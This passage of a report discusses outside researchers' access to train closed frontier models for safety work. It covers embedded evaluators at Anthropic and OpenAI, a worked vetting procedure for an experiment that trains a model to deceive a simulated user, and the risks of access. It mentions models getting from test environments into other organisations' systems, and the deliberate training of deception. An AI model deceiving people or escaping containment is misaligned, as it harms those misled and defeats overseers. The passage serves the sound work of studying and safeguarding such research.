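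Meanwhile, safety researchers had to work with Claude Fable, the more restricted public model. Some said its safeguards interrupted their work, even on toy models, though another had used it for similar research all day without trouble. Among evaluation organisations, METR tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions before the model's release, but a commenter reported that Apollo Research could not use Fable without its filters on AI research.

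The post is mainly about using strong models to speed up safety work. Its author does not expect a lack of fine-tuning to matter much for this, because the companies will already have trained their models well for similar tasks. A commenter replied that training interfaces look "much more important" for studying the models themselves. Most of the 2026 programmes support using models for safety work, but researchers who want reward access need it to study the models.

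### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei wanted the evaluators to report incidents, check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

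A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was talking to others. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, reports that the six have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

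Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say publicly that it has removed something and whether it agrees with the reason.

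OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord that it and other companies had signed in late September.

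Neither company has publicly promised that these evaluators can run their own RL. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators will be able to observe training and examine how the company builds its models. That could reveal a good deal about how misbehaviour arises. METR's team might conceivably also be able to start training runs, if the risk assessment staff whose tools it shares can. But the evaluators' job is to check the company's work, and training Claude to deceive people in order to answer a scientific question would be quite a different job.

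### A worked request

Suppose a university group wants to study whether a model that learns to deceive one person starts to deceive others. The group asks a provider for permission to run RL on a closed frontier model, rewarding it for deceiving a simulated user played by another language model. The illustrative procedure below combines safeguards from Bucknall and Trager, Charnock and colleagues, and the screening methods in earlier sections. No provider is known to use this combination.

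The provider first checks who is applying. OpenAI already required an identity check for its RL service, and here the university would also confirm that each named person works on the project. This makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher and gives the provider an institution to hold responsible. The group has to wait a few days and share some personal information. A researcher without an institution might not pass this step.

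To show its purpose, the group next submits a plan that explains the research question, the training it wants to do and who will handle the model. An independent board checks whether the project makes sense and whether an open-weight model would do instead. A convincing plan is harder to fake than a job title, so this step helps guard against people using research as a cover story. But the group has to reveal an unpublished idea, perhaps wait several weeks, and predict what it will want to do before seeing any results.

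The provider then reviews the reward function. Reviewers will already expect from the plan that it rewards deception, so they need to look for anything the plan didn't mention. They could use it to score some openly harmful answers, as Huang and colleagues do in Bait. If those answers scored well even though they deceived nobody, the group would need to explain why. This review protects against a customer who gets approval for one experiment and runs another. It also slows the work, because researchers often rewrite a reward function after a model finds a loophole in it, but the provider could approve minor changes in advance.

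The provider does the training on a separate copy of the model with no connection to the internet or to other customers, so the model can deceive only a simulated user. This addresses the danger that a deceptive model will reach real people, and it prevents the group from testing the model on volunteers or giving it online tools. But isolation can fail. Tom's Guide reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have had models get from test environments into other organisations' systems. An experiment that consists only of conversation is easier to contain because the model doesn't need any tools.

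Before the group can use the trained model, an auditing agent examines it. The provider is looking for changes other than deception, such as a willingness to help with weapons, because deception alone is no reason to block this model. Those changes might also be what the researchers hoped to find, since emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour beyond what was trained. Deleting the model would then make little sense, but the provider could restrict it to fewer people and a fixed set of questions until the board had reviewed the results.

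The provider logs every request to the finished model and gives each researcher a separate account that expires when the project ends. If a member of the group used the model to write scams, or somebody stole a password, the log would show what happened and on whose account. The log would also reveal the group's failed experiments and half-formed ideas to the provider.

The weights never leave the provider's servers, so nobody can publish a copy or remove the remaining safeguards on their own hardware. This seriously limits researchers, who can examine the model's internal activity only if the provider builds tools for it, which the provider may hesitate to do. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

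Finally, the provider deletes the model, which ends the risk that someone will steal or reuse it later. This step probably harms the science most, for the same reason as the retirement of o4-mini. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication needs stable access. As a compromise, the provider could keep the model locked away for a year or two after publication and run tests on it for other researchers. The deceptive model would remain in storage, but only the provider could use it.

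### Objections to vetting

Vetted access would let providers choose who studies their failings. A company could reject a critic on security grounds, and outsiders would not know whether that was the real reason. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this complaint about embedded evaluators, whose authority Anthropic can revoke at any time. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does, since the two companies already run a joint business group.

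CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports, which answers part of the objection, and a provider could offer researchers the same terms. Thinking Machines Lab's grant holders, by contrast, need approval before publishing. An independent board would also make it harder for a company to reject an application out of spite, though the company could still close the whole programme. METR can complain about poor access in a widely read report, but a rejected university group has no such platform. It would therefore help if providers published how many requests they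 refused and why.

Vetting also tends to favour people who are already well connected. *What independent AI safety researchers actually need* warns of a "two-tier research ecosystem" in which established organisations have privileged access and everyone else uses what is public. The worked request has this problem because it relies on an employer to confirm identity and share responsibility. An established safety organisation could vouch for independent researchers and supervise their work, and the provider could start newcomers on less dangerous projects. Bucknall and Trager see a similar role for a third-party body, but caution that it might raise the barriers to entry or concentrate power in the leading companies. Some exclusion seems unavoidable with the strongest models, but it is harder to defend for a small model that bluffs about trivia.

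AI companies do safety research themselves, so a group that submits a detailed plan for review may be handing it to a competitor. Charnock's division of duties would help, because the employees who review projects would not work on research and a contract would forbid them to pass anything on. Researchers are also developing tools that let outsiders test a model without either side revealing everything to the other, but Charnock and colleagues think these need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Even with better tools, complete privacy would undermine misuse screening, because a provider that couldn't see the reward function, the rollouts or the requests to the trained model would have little left to monitor.

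That leaves the possibility that vetting works and someone misuses the access anyway, through a stolen account or a dishonest member of an honest group. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* replies that AI companies already run this risk with their own employees. If the outsiders are few by comparison, say one for every five employees with access, the total need not rise much. Roughly:

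added risk = (outsiders / employees) × (risk per outsider / risk per employee)

With one outsider for every five employees and equal risk per person, total risk rises by 20%. If each outsider is five times as risky, perhaps because universities have weaker computer security, total risk doubles. Nobody has published figures for either kind of risk, so the calculation mainly shows how much the total depends on the outsiders' security.

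The commenter also expects companies to want training interfaces that are safe even if an employee is an adversary. A company that had built one for its staff could then open it to outsiders fairly cheaply. Limits on each account would further reduce the harm. In the worked request, someone who stole a researcher's password would get temporary, logged use of one deceptive model, and would need a new approval to train it to do anything else.
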